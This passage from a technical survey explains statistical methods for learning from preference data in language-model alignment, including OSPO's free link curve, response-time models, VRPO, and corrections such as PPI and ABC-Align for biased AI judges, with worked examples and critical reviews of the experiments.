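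If the curve is left free, the labels can't determine the scale of the index, because doubling every index and stretching the curve to match gives the same choice probabilities. The KL budget fixes the scale, since only one scale uses exactly $\kappa$.

If the data contain many different gaps, rescaling is the only change to the index that the developer can offset by changing the curve. Any other change would create a worse ambiguity, but it is ruled out because indices add up, so the index of A over C is the index of A over B plus that of B over C. A transformed index $m(t)$ would also have to add up, so that $m(u+v) = m(u) + m(v)$, and the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines through zero. With only A, B and C, there are too few gaps, and any rewards that keep the order and make the gap between B and C the larger one would fit equally well. A real dataset has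 many prompts with different gaps, and the same curve must explain all of them.

### Fitting the curve and the policy together

Kallus's orthogonalized method, OSPO, adapts an estimator that Roger Klein and Richard Spady published in 1993. It works as follows:

1. Compute the index of each labelled pair from the current policy and the reference policy.
2. Estimate the curve by regressing the labels on the index. The simplest choice is kernel regression, which predicts the label of a pair by averaging the labels of other pairs with a similar index.
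3. Compute how probable the fitted curve $\hat g_\theta$ makes the observed labels, using the log-likelihood $z\log \hat g_\theta(t_\theta) + (1-z)\log(1-\hat g_\theta(t_\theta))$, where $z$ is 1 if the labeller preferred $y_1$. Adjust the policy slightly to raise the average.
4. Recompute the indices, refit the curve and repeat.
5. After training, check that a higher index goes with more wins, and reverse the sign of the index if it doesn't.
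6. Rescale the policy to use the KL budget, with $\pi_\beta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-1/\beta}\,\pi_\theta^{\,1/\beta}$.

The fifth step is necessary because the regression doesn't force the curve to rise. If every index had the wrong sign, a falling curve would fit the labels just as well, and the policy would favour the worst responses. For a language model, the last step is approximate because the developer mixes the two models' scores for each next token rather than their probabilities for whole responses.

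Refitting the curve for each policy makes the method insensitive to small errors in the curve. Near the best policy, a small change to the policy raises the index of some pairs and lowers that of others. Refitting absorbs the average change among pairs with the same index, so the remaining changes in their predicted probabilities average zero. An error in the curve is the same for all pairs with the same index, so its effects on them cancel to first order.

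### The bound and the smoothness it needs

Kallus measures how far the learned policy's log-ratios are from the ideal ones, after the best rescaling and a shift for each prompt. Call this distance $\rho$. Let $\zeta$ be the largest error of the fitted curve for any policy in the class, and let $\Gamma$ measure how quickly that error changes as the index moves away from the true one. With enough labelled pairs, the following holds with high probability for some constant $C$:

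$$\rho \;\le\; C\,\big[(1+\Gamma)\,q_n + \zeta\,(\Gamma+\zeta)\big].$$

With $n$ labelled pairs, the term $q_n$ is $\sqrt{v\log n/n}$ for a policy class with finite complexity $v$ and $n^{-1/(2+p)}$ for richer classes, where $p$ is between 0 and 2 and grows with the richness of the class. After rescaling to the KL budget, the difference between the learned and ideal policies is at most a constant times $\rho$.

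The bound has no term proportional to $\zeta$ alone, so a small error in the curve affects the policy only through products of errors. The effect on reward is even smaller. Because both policies use the same KL budget, the loss in true reward equals the loss on the penalized objective, which the exact formula gives as $\beta^*\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. For small differences, this loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the policies, so the curve's error has a roughly fourth-order effect on reward. The squaring also explains why even the badly distorted Bradley-Terry fit lowered true reward by only 0.06 in the example.

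The product terms shrink fast only if the curve is smooth. Let $s=1$ mean that the curve has a bounded slope and $s=2$ that the slope itself changes at a bounded rate. With $m$ pairs for the regression, $\zeta(\Gamma+\zeta)$ shrinks roughly as

$$m^{-(2s-1)/(2s+1)}.$$

Kallus shows that with $s$ above 3/2 this term shrinks faster than $m^{-1/2}$, so estimating the curve doesn't slow the overall rate. With 10,000 pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the term is about 0.046 for $s=1$ and 0.004 for $s=2$, compared with 0.01 for $m^{-1/2}$. To benefit from the extra smoothness, the developer has to fit a line to the labels near each index value rather than average them, as plain kernel regression does.

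The theorem also requires the curve to keep rising over the whole range of indices. If labellers always chose the better response once the gap passed two points, their choices would contain no information about whether a gap was three points or ten.

Realizability, which requires the policy class to contain the best policy, is a stronger assumption. When it fails, the single-index model still describes the labels, but no policy in the class has the right index. OSPO should then approach the policy that best fits the labels, which may not be the one closest to $\pi^*$. Kallus gives no guarantee for this case.

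All pairs must also share one curve relating reward gap to win rate. This assumption fails in Xing's example, where labellers miss some merits more often than others, so the same reward gap gives different win rates depending on what causes it. If each pair can have its own curve, and we assume only that the better response wins more than half the time, the labels show which response is better but generally not by how much, which is also needed to optimize a KL-limited policy.

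### Tests with simulated preferences

Kallus compared OSPO with DPO and two other methods that leave the curve free. Profiled SPO (PSPO) fits the best non-decreasing curve for each policy. It finds the right policy with unlimited data, but its objective is rough and hard to optimize, and Kallus proves no rate for it. Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating a curve by comparing pairs with other pairs. It tries to give a higher index to pairs that the first response won than to pairs that it lost. In practice, it uses the smooth loss

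$$\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i+s_j)}\big)$$

for every two labelled pairs $i$ and $j$, where $s_i$ is the index with the preferred response placed first. DPO's loss is the same but with $s_i$ alone. The smooth loss brings back some dependence on the logistic curve, and Kallus's theorem for RSPO doesn't cover it.

Kallus ran the synthetic test 1,000 times, with 10 possible responses, a uniform reference policy and 1,000 labelled pairs. A randomly chosen neural network defined the true reward, and the learned policies had the same architecture, so realizability held. The link was the same as in the example with A, B and C, except that the random bonus ranged from 0, which gives the logistic curve, to 1.5.

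All the methods did well with the logistic curve. DPO and RSPO got worse as the bonus grew, though RSPO handled small bonuses. PSPO's reward stayed roughly flat, and OSPO earned the most reward at every level of misspecification. The experiment met all of OSPO's main assumptions, so this is good evidence that OSPO works when they hold.

The language model test was much smaller. Kallus fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and generated two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the true rewards, and a link with a random bonus turned them into simulated choices. DPO again got worse as the curve moved away from the logistic one. The three methods with a free curve held up better, though OSPO and PSPO were noisy and RSPO was the most stable.

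The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the experiment had only four replications and evaluated each policy on 64 prompts. Each run also trained for only 100 steps with four pairs per step, so it used at most 400 of the 5,000 pairs. OSPO estimated its curve from those pairs, using indices stored during training that it didn't update as the policy changed. Kallus also mixed a 5% share of the logistic curve into the OSPO and PSPO estimates to stabilize training. The noise may therefore come from this small-scale implementation, and the experiment can't show whether OSPO would beat DPO with a full training run or real labellers.

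### Learning from how long people take to choose

OSPO assumes less about human choice than Bradley-Terry does. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes more, but also uses the time people take to choose, because they tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the two are close.

They use the EZ diffusion model from psychology. A person accumulates noisy evidence about two options. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap $r$, with random fluctuations, and the person chooses when the total reaches $+a$ or $-a$. A higher barrier $a$ means a more cautious person. Let $Y$ be $+1$ if the person picks the first option and $-1$ otherwise, and let $T$ be the decision time. The model implies

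$$P(Y=1) = \sigma(2ar), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}.$$

The first formula is Bradley-Terry with a different scale. With $a=1$, the two formulas combine into $r = \mathbb{E}[Y]/\mathbb{E}[T]$, so the reward gap is the average choice divided by the average time.

A simple way to use this is to estimate the mean time $t$ for each comparison and then choose the reward that minimizes the average of $(Y - r\,t)^2$. Any error in $t$ carries straight into the reward. The orthogonal loss adds a correction that uses a rough preliminary estimate $\tilde r$ of the reward gap:

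$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - (T-t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2\Big].$$

Write $r_0$ and $t_0$ for the true reward gap and mean time. If the reward model is flexible enough, minimizing this loss gives

$$r = r_0 + \frac{(t_0-t)(r_0-\tilde r)}{t}.$$

As in doubly robust estimation, the remaining error is proportional to the product of two errors, one in the estimated mean time and one in the preliminary estimate of the gap. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the estimated mean time is 10% too high. The simple method gives 1.82, while the orthogonal loss, with a preliminary gap estimate of 1.6, gives 1.96.

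The orthogonal loss therefore protects against errors in two nuisances, the mean decision time and the preliminary reward, but not against a wrong choice curve. If people don't follow the diffusion model, the identity between reward, choice and time fails, and the loss can't correct the resulting error.

Reading time causes a related problem. A recorded response time includes the time needed to read the options, which the developer has to subtract. An error in this delay seems to have a first-order effect under Sawarni and colleagues' formula, although they state that the effect is second-order. If the developer subtracts too little, both $T$ and the estimate of its mean are too high by the same amount $\epsilon$. The error cancels from $T-t$, so the correction doesn't remove it, and the loss gives $r_0t_0/(t_0+\epsilon)$, which differs from $r_0$ to first order in $\epsilon$. This matters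 for language models because long responses take longer to read.

### An exponential gain for clear preferences

Response times help most when people nearly always make the same choice. The table shows the model's predictions with $a=1$ for one comparison that many people make. The last two columns give the variance of the estimated gap multiplied by the number of labels, based on Sawarni and colleagues' variance formulas for linear rewards.

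| Reward gap | Better option chosen | Mean time | Variance, choices only | Variance, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 101 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 5,507 | 5.0 |

Reward gaps of 3 and 5 produce almost identical choices, but people decide 40% faster when the gap is 5. With choices alone, the variance grows exponentially with the gap, but adding response times makes it grow only in proportion to the gap once the gap is large. At a gap of 3, a developer would need about 34 times as many labels without response times.

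The advantage of using response times will usually be smaller in a mixed dataset, because a linear reward model can learn about large reward gaps from close comparisons, where response times add little.

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on linear rewards, on rewards from random neural networks, and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 text-to-image examples. In all three settings, the orthogonal loss estimated the reward more accurately than the simple method or ordinary logistic regression. But they simulated every choice and response time from the diffusion model of human choice, even for Pick-a-Pic, so the experiments provide no evidence about how well that model describes people.

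Better reward estimates also didn't always lead to better decisions. In one neural-network experiment, Sawarni and colleagues varied the barrier and trained on 2,000 comparisons. With a barrier of 2.5, the mean squared error was 20.2 with choices only, 13.2 when the simple method added response times, and 10.1 when an orthogonal loss did. The regret from picking the option with the higher estimated reward was 0.376, 0.317 and 0.309, respectively. With a barrier of 0.5, the two methods that used response times had the same regret to three decimal places. Most of the improvement in decisions came from using response times, and orthogonality added little.

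The method described so far produces a reward model. Sawarni and colleagues describe how to write the reward in terms of a policy, as DPO does, but leave that version of the method for future work.

### Reducing variance with a second preference model

Some developers may prefer to keep a simple reward model they know is wrong, because it takes little compute and fits existing training software. Variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) makes such a model less noisy. Ye, Zhou and colleagues, some of whom also developed DRPO, introduced it in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025).

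VRPO uses two models. The primary model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, or a policy trained with DPO. The auxiliary model is a more flexible preference model, which the developer trains beforehand and which can represent cyclic preferences. Let $\ell_\theta(y_1,y_2,z)$ be the primary model's usual loss on a labelled pair, and let $\bar\ell_\theta(y_1,y_2)$ be its expected loss if the auxiliary model's predictions were correct. VRPO minimizes

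$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\ell_\theta(y_1,y_2,z) \;-\; \bar\ell_\theta(y_1,y_2) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1',y_2'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\bar\ell_\theta(y_1',y_2')\Big].$$

The last term uses new, unlabeled pairs of responses from the reference policy. If the recorded responses came from the same policy, the two added terms cancel on average, whatever the auxiliary model predicts. The objective then keeps its expected value but depends less on which responses the reference policy happened to produce. VRPO also avoids the large importance weights that make DRPO noisy, because it samples the new responses from the reference policy instead of the policy being trained.

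In the example of responses A, B and C, Bradley-Terry can't match all three preference rates, so the fitted rewards are a compromise that depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. If comparisons of A and B are overrepresented by chance, the fitted rewards shift. VRPO reduces this noise by using new pairs to restore the mix that the reference policy would produce on average. A correct primary model wouldn't need this correction, because it could match all three rates at once. Ye and colleagues prove that, with a correct primary model, the reduction in variance disappears in large samples.

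Lower variance brings the fitted model closer to the compromise that Bradley-Terry would reach with unlimited data. Lower bias would bring that compromise closer to the truth, and VRPO doesn't do this when the reference policy is known. With unlimited labels it would still give gaps of 0.34 and 3.31 in the example, and the policy would still give A only 59% of the time. Ye and colleagues' formula for the expected regret makes the difference explicit:

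$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \approx R(\bar\theta) + \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\,(-\nabla^2 J(\bar\theta))\big).$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the compromise, $R(\bar\theta)$ is its regret, and $J$ is the true average reward. VRPO reduces $\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)$ but doesn't change $R(\bar\theta)$. Collecting more labels also reduces the variance but not the regret, so VRPO is most useful when labels are scarce, and correcting the link function matters more once they are plentiful.

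Ye and colleagues also call VRPO doubly robust, because it finds the right parameters if either the reference policy or the auxiliary model is correct. That result requires a correct primary model, so it does not protect against a wrong link function.

In the experiment with film reviews, the primary model was correct by construction. VRPO reached an expected reward of about 0.95 out of 1 when the other two inputs were both correct, 0.80 to 0.95 when one was, and less than 0.80 when neither was. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, GPT-4o-mini preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. The gains on Reddit summaries were modest, probably because the reference model again didn't match the policy that generated the data.

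The dialogue result is large, but lower variance may not explain all of it. VRPO used a different loss from DPO to keep training stable, though DPO did slightly worse when Ye and colleagues gave it the same loss. VRPO also used a second preference model to score new pairs that DPO never saw, and DPO might have closed part of the gap with those pairs. In the film review test, VRPO beat DPO even when VRPO's auxiliary model was DPO's own estimated reward. The theory doesn't predict this gain, which Ye and colleagues attribute to DPO's poor fit.

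### When no single reward ranks the options

All three methods rely on a single reward or policy index to rank the responses. If a population prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no link function can make such a ranking correct. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, drop the ranking and estimate a payoff matrix, which records how much more often each option wins than loses against each other option for a given prompt. They correct every entry with weighted residuals and then find a mix of options that no other mix beats on average, apart from a small regularization term. In a test with ten language models and 8,742 prompts, the most that an opponent could gain against the chosen mix was 0.380 with the correction and 0.398 without it. In a driving task, the difference was within the noise. The method chooses among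 existing models and doesn't train a policy, so it hasn't been tested on the enormous number of responses that a language model can write.

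## Can a few human labels correct a biased AI judge during training?

A developer who can afford only a few hundred human labels can often get hundreds of thousands from an AI judge, which is a language model or reward model that scores responses or picks the better of two. But the judge's labels contain systematic errors, such as a bias towards long answers, that don't average out as the developer collects more labels. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the judge's labels over many examples, then subtracts the judge's average error, measured on a few examples that people have also labelled.

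### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer model A's responses to model B's. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the judge picks A in comparison $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be the human choice. With $N$ comparisons that only the judge has labelled and $n$ that people have labelled too, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big).$$

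Say people prefer A 60% of the time. The judge agrees with them on 90% of the comparisons that A wins but on only 70% of those that B wins, so it picks A 66% of the time. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for this situation. With 10,000 comparisons for the judge alone and 200 with human labels, they imply the following:

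| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 66% | 0.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 60% | 3.5 points |
| PPI | 60% | 3.0 points |
| PPI with a tuned weight | 60% | 2.7 points |

The last row uses PPI++, a variant that adds a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\big).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average human label, and $\bar f_N$ and $\bar f_n$ are the judge's averages on the large and small sets. If both sets are random samples of the same comparisons, the difference in brackets is zero on average, so any fixed $\lambda$ gives an unbiased estimate. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary PPI. The best $\lambda$ here is 0.63, and it would be lower for a less accurate judge.

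PPI has the same form as the doubly robust correction, with the judge in place of the reward model. Let $R_i$ be 1 if people labelled example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $e$ be the chance that they did. The doubly robust estimate over all $N+n$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{N+n}\sum_{i}\Big[f(x_i) + \frac{R_i}{e}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

With $e = n/(N+n)$, this equals $\hat\theta_\lambda$ with $\lambda = N/(N+n)$. In the example, $1/e$ is 51, so each human correction represents 51 examples. The developer chose which examples to send to people and so knows $e$, just as a developer who generated the labelled responses knows the reference probabilities. Because $e$, one of the two nuisances, is exactly right, the estimate stays unbiased however bad the judge is.

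This guarantee depends on choosing the human-labelled examples at random. Suppose the judge overstates A's win rate by 10 points on the hardest fifth of prompts and by 2 points on the rest, for an average error of 3.6 points. If people label only the hard prompts, the correction subtracts 10 points and the estimate ends up 6.4 points too low. The developer can still have hard prompts labelled more often, as long as every prompt has some chance of a human label and the developer weights each label by the inverse of that chance.

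### Correcting a gradient

Training also relies on estimating averages. At each step, the developer computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, by averaging over a batch of examples. For a reward model or DPO, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\big(\sigma(m) - y\big)\,\nabla m,$$

where $m$ is the model's current reward gap between the two responses and $y$ is the label. Replacing a human label with the judge's changes only the number in brackets. When the two agree, the gradients are identical and there is nothing to correct.

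Banghua Zhu and colleagues brought this kind of correction into training in 2023 with doubly robust self-training, which sets the weight on the machine labels in advance. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, adjust the weight during training instead. Their method, PP-SSL, uses the gradient

$$g_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,\big(\tilde g_{\text{judge}} - g_{\text{judge}}\big).$$

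The term $g_{\text{human}}$ uses human labels and $g_{\text{judge}}$ uses machine labels on the same $n$ examples, while $\tilde g_{\text{judge}}$ uses machine labels on $N$ others. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't change the average gradient, so the value that minimizes the gradient's expected squared length also minimizes its variance. PP-SSL therefore adjusts $\lambda$ after each step to shorten the gradient, which doesn't require knowing the judge's accuracy. In Shoham and colleagues' regression and classification experiments, when the judge did badly on one subgroup of the data, this worked better than adding uncorrected machine labels or fixing $\lambda$ in advance.

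### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

PP-SSL always gives human labels full weight, and their noise limits how much machine labels can help. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, allow a smaller weight, which lets some of the judge's bias back in. Their gradient has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat g = a\,g_{\text{human}} + b\,\tilde g_{\text{judge}} + (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{judge}}.$$

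Let $B$ be the size of the judge's gradient bias, the gap between the average gradients from machine and human labels. The bias of $\hat g$ is $(1-a)B$. When $a=1$, this bias is zero and the formula reduces to PP-SSL with $b=\lambda$. The value of $b$ affects only the noise.

Write $\sigma_h^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ for the variance of a single example's gradient under human and machine labels, and $C$ for their covariance. The mean squared error of the gradient is

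$$(1-a)^2B^2 + \frac{a^2\sigma_h^2 + (1-a-b)^2\sigma_f^2 + 2a(1-a-b)\,C}{n} + \frac{b^2\sigma_f^2}{N}.$$

The first term is squared bias, the second is noise from the examples with human labels, and the third is noise from the examples that only the judge labelled.

To find the best unbiased correction, set $a=1$ and choose $b$ to minimize the remaining terms. The best value is $b=\frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{C}{\sigma_f^2}$, and it leaves a variance of

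$$\frac{S}{n} + \frac{C^2}{(N+n)\,\sigma_f^2}, \qquad S = \sigma_h^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}.$$

More machine labels shrink only the second part of the variance, so the variance can't fall below $S/n$. $S$ is the part of the variation in human-label gradients that a multiple of the judge's gradients can't predict. $S$ is zero only if the two sets of gradients are perfectly correlated.

Frankel and colleagues prove this floor for corrections that multiply the judge's gradients by a single number, such as those in PPI, doubly robust self-training and PP-SSL. A more flexible unbiased correction could predict the human gradients better and get below $S/n$, but it would still have its own floor, because no judge can predict the random part of an individual person's choice.

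If the developer also adjusts $a$ and has unlimited machine labels, the best weights and the resulting error are

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}, \qquad b^* = (1-a^*) + a^*\frac{C}{\sigma_f^2}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{B^2\cdot S/n}{B^2+S/n}.$$

This error is always smaller than both the squared bias of the judge and the variance floor, unless one of them is zero. Take $\sigma_h^2=\sigma_f^2=1$, $C=0.8$, $n=100$ and $B^2=0.001$:

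| Gradient | $a$ | $b$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| PPI | 1 | 1 | 0.0040 |
| Best unbiased correction | 1 | 0.80 | 0.0036 |
| Machine labels only | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Best biased correction | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.0008 |

The best unbiased correction is as accurate as about 280 human labels alone, and the best biased correction is as accurate as about 1,280. But most of the biased correction's gain comes from the judge already being good, since machine labels alone have an error of 0.0010. The human labels matter more when the judge is worse. With a squared bias of 0.01, machine labels alone are no better than human labels alone, while the best biased correction has an error of 0.0026 and the best unbiased correction stays at 0.0036.

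Allowing bias in the correction also helps less as the number of human labels grows. With 10,000 labels and the original judge, the best biased correction improves on the best unbiased one by only 3.5%.

### Bias and noise over many steps

The formula counts squared bias and variance equally at each step, but bias can do more harm over a whole training run. Noise pushes the parameters in different directions at different steps and partly cancels, while bias can keep pushing in the same direction. In Frankel and colleagues' convergence bound, with a suitably small step size, the noise term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, but the bias term doesn't shrink. With fresh human labels at every step, an unbiased correction would therefore work better over a long enough run.

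But a developer with few labels has to reuse them. If 100 labels happen to overrepresent people who like short answers, every pass through the data repeats that error, and the noise behaves like a bias. Accepting some bias to reduce noise makes more sense here, although the theory assumes that each batch is new.

The developer doesn't know $B$, $S$ or $C$, so ABC-Align has to learn the weights during training. It can't just shorten the gradient as PP-SSL does, because lowering $a$ also changes the average gradient. If the judge's bias points against the true gradient, the two partly cancel, and the result is shorter but worse. ABC-Align estimates this effect and subtracts it. To make the estimate, it splits the human-labelled examples into halves and multiplies the human gradient from one half by the gap between the human and judge gradients from the other, so that no example's noise is multiplied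 by itself.

Frankel and colleagues prove that the weights chosen this way do nearly as well as the best fixed pair, on average over a long run. In their experiments they smooth the estimate over time, which makes training steadier but weakens the guarantee. An extended version keeps a running estimate of the judge's bias and subtracts it. The bias eventually disappears, but the proven rate is very slow, at $1/\log T$.

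### Results for reward models and DPO

Frankel and colleagues first tested ABC-Align in a simulation with 50 human-labelled pairs, 5,000 machine-labelled pairs and a simple linear reward. With an accurate judge, ABC-Align nearly matched training on machine labels alone and beat the unbiased corrections, mainly on pairs with similar rewards. As the judge got worse, ABC-Align gave more weight to the human labels, and its accuracy fell gradually.

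They then trained reward models on Skywork Reward Preference, a dataset of 80,000 pairs, by fitting only the output layer of a language model with 3 billion parameters. They kept the original labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and simulated a judge on the rest by flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of those labels at random. ABC-Align was the most accurate method in every combination. In the hardest combination, with 1% human labels and 20% flips, it ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone.

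Random flips are a mild test, because they make preferences look weaker without reversing them. If 90% of people prefer a response, a judge with 20% random flips still picks it 74% of the time. A reward model trained on enough of these labels would still rank the responses correctly. Frankel and colleagues therefore also used real models as judges, with human labels on 5% of the pairs:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Human labels only | Uncorrected mix | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
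|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Random output layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Uncorrected machine labels did harm when the judge was poor, and both corrections prevented this. But the theory doesn't explain all of its advantage for ABC-Align. ABC-Align gained 5 points from a judge that agreed with people no more often than chance, and it did better with the 74% judge than with the 82% one. Part of the gain may come from something other than information in the machine labels. For instance, random labels could keep the reward model from overfitting a small dataset.

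Another experiment tested whether the weights need to change during training. With 5% human labels and 10% flips, fixed weights of about 80% on machine labels and 20% on human labels reached 69%, slightly more than ABC-Align's 68%. PP-SSL reached 67% with its best fixed weight but only 64% with its own tuning. ABC-Align's automatic tuning seems to save the developer a search over fixed weights but not to produce better results. ABC-Align also scored well below the 77% it reached in the harder setting of the main experiment, which makes the absolute size of its gains hard to judge.

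For DPO, Frankel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs, again with 10% of the machine labels flipped:

| Share of trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Uncorrected mix | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

ABC-Align did better with 5% of the trusted labels than ordinary DPO did with 30%. The scores measure how often the policy's implied reward ranks held-out pairs correctly, not whether the policy writes better responses. The experiment shows that a few clean labels can correct many noisy ones, but it doesn't test human judgment, because UltraFeedback's labels came from an AI model.

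### Correcting the judge during reinforcement learning

The most demanding experiment used GRPO, which scores several responses to each prompt and trains the policy on their advantages within the group. A trusted source and the judge both score the responses to some prompts, and only the judge scores the rest. ABC-Align computes separate advantages from each set of scores, then mixes the gradients. Mixing the scores first would give a different result, because GRPO divides each set of scores by its own standard deviation. ABC-Align also re-estimates the judge's bias and the gradient variances from each new batch, since they change as the policy changes.

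Frankel and colleagues tested this on grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model and eight responses per prompt. With ABC-Align, the model solved 72.1% of held-out problems when 5% of the prompts had trusted scores, and 75.2% when 30% did. With PP-SSL, it solved 1.5 to 2 percentage points fewer.

The trusted scores came from checking answers automatically, which costs almost nothing. The method needs trusted scores for the new responses the policy generates at every step, and people would have to supply them for qualities such as tone or helpfulness. A run of 500 steps with 16 trusted prompts per step and eight responses per prompt would take 64,000 human ratings. A developer could use scores from a reward model fitted to human labels instead, but the correction would then pull the judge towards that reward model, including its errors.

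### Why evaluating a fixed model is easier

Corrections for AI judges are better established in evaluation than in training. When evaluating a finished model, a developer can have people label a random sample of its responses, which measures the judge's error on the same kind of response the judge scored. During training, the policy's responses keep changing, so an error measured earlier may no longer apply.

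Optimization also favors policies whose corrected estimates are too high by chance. If a developer compares 20 equally good versions of a policy, using unbiased estimates of their win rates with independent standard errors of 3 points, the highest estimate will be about 5.6 points too high on average. New human labels on the chosen version would reveal the overestimate. A training run makes a similar selection at every step, among far more possible policies.

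For a single fixed model, the remaining question is how to use the labels most efficiently. Chen and colleagues compare PPI with the Rogan-Gladen method, an older correction from medical testing. Rogan-Gladen estimates how often the judge is right when people prefer A and when they prefer B, then uses these two rates to infer from the judge's total how often people prefer A. They prove that PPI has a lower variance in large samples. In the earlier win-rate example, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a standard error of 4.4 points, which is worse than using the 200 human labels alone.

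They also show that the best correction predicts the human label from the judge's label. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight already does this. On a five-point scale it may not, because human scores may not be linearly related to the judge's scores. A flexible model of that relationship can then reduce the variance further.

These corrections have limits in evaluation too. Frankel and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is a problem for developers of the strongest models, who may not have a more accurate judge. Frankel and colleagues also cite a result that PPI++ can be worse than using human labels alone when the judge's labels correlate too weakly with the human labels.

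Ranking several models requires more than one win rate. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer choose what the ranking should measure, such as each model's average win rate against the others. A flexible model or an AI judge predicts the preferences, and a doubly robust correction removes the first-order effect of its errors. The confidence intervals remain valid even if the judge is poor, and developers can use the same theory to choose which comparisons people should label when money is limited.

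This method makes two assumptions about which comparisons get human labels. First, every pair of models must have some chance of a human label on every kind of prompt. Second, for a given prompt, whether a comparison gets a label can't depend on which response the person would prefer. A developer who randomly chooses which comparisons people label satisfies both assumptions. The second could fail on a public website where visitors decide whether to vote, if they vote mainly when they dislike a particular model's answer.

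Developers can also have human annotators compare machine labels, which is cheaper than having them find the true label. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider two AI models that each guess the label for an example. An annotator either finds the true label or says which guess is closer to it. The best budget always includes some true labels, because without them even unlimited comparisons wouldn't give the right answer. Whether to buy comparisons as well depends on how much information they provide for their cost.

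### Learning from copies and clicks

Chatbot users also give feedback without being asked, for instance when they copy or share a response. This feedback is plentiful, but the developer no longer decides which responses get a label. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this with a method called ImplicitRM.

A user who doesn't copy a response may dislike it, or may like it but have no reason to copy it. The chance of copying depends on the kind of response. Suppose 60% of users like a factual answer and 60% like a conversational reply, but users who like them copy the factual answer 50% of the time and the conversational reply 5% of the time. If users never copy responses they dislike, the copy rates are 30% and 3%. A reward model that treats every uncopied response as bad would then rate the factual answer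 far above the conversational reply, even though users like them equally often.

ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate the chance that a user likes a response and another to estimate the chance that the user acts on it. When a user doesn't copy a response, the two estimates are combined to give the probability that the user liked it anyway. In the example, this probability is 43% for the factual answer and 59% for the conversational reply. The reward model is trained on each uncopied response as partly good and partly bad, in those proportions. Training alternates between updating these probabilities and updating the two models.

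The result is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct, which is a strong assumption. The copy rate is only the product of the chance that a user likes a response and the chance that a user who likes it copies it. A 30% copy rate could mean that 60% of users like the response and half of them copy it, or that 30% like it and all of them copy it. Even unlimited data can't distinguish these cases without further assumptions about what affects each chance. In PPI, by contrast, the developer knows the chance of a label and doesn't have to infer it from the same data. ImplicitRM also assumes that users copy only responses they like, so it doesn't account for accidental clicks or people who copy a bad answer to complain about it.

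Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets, simulating which users would act. The reward model explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% when every uncopied response was labeled bad. A standard doubly robust method did worse than that simple approach on two of the three datasets, because it corrected for which users act but still counted missing copies as dislikes.

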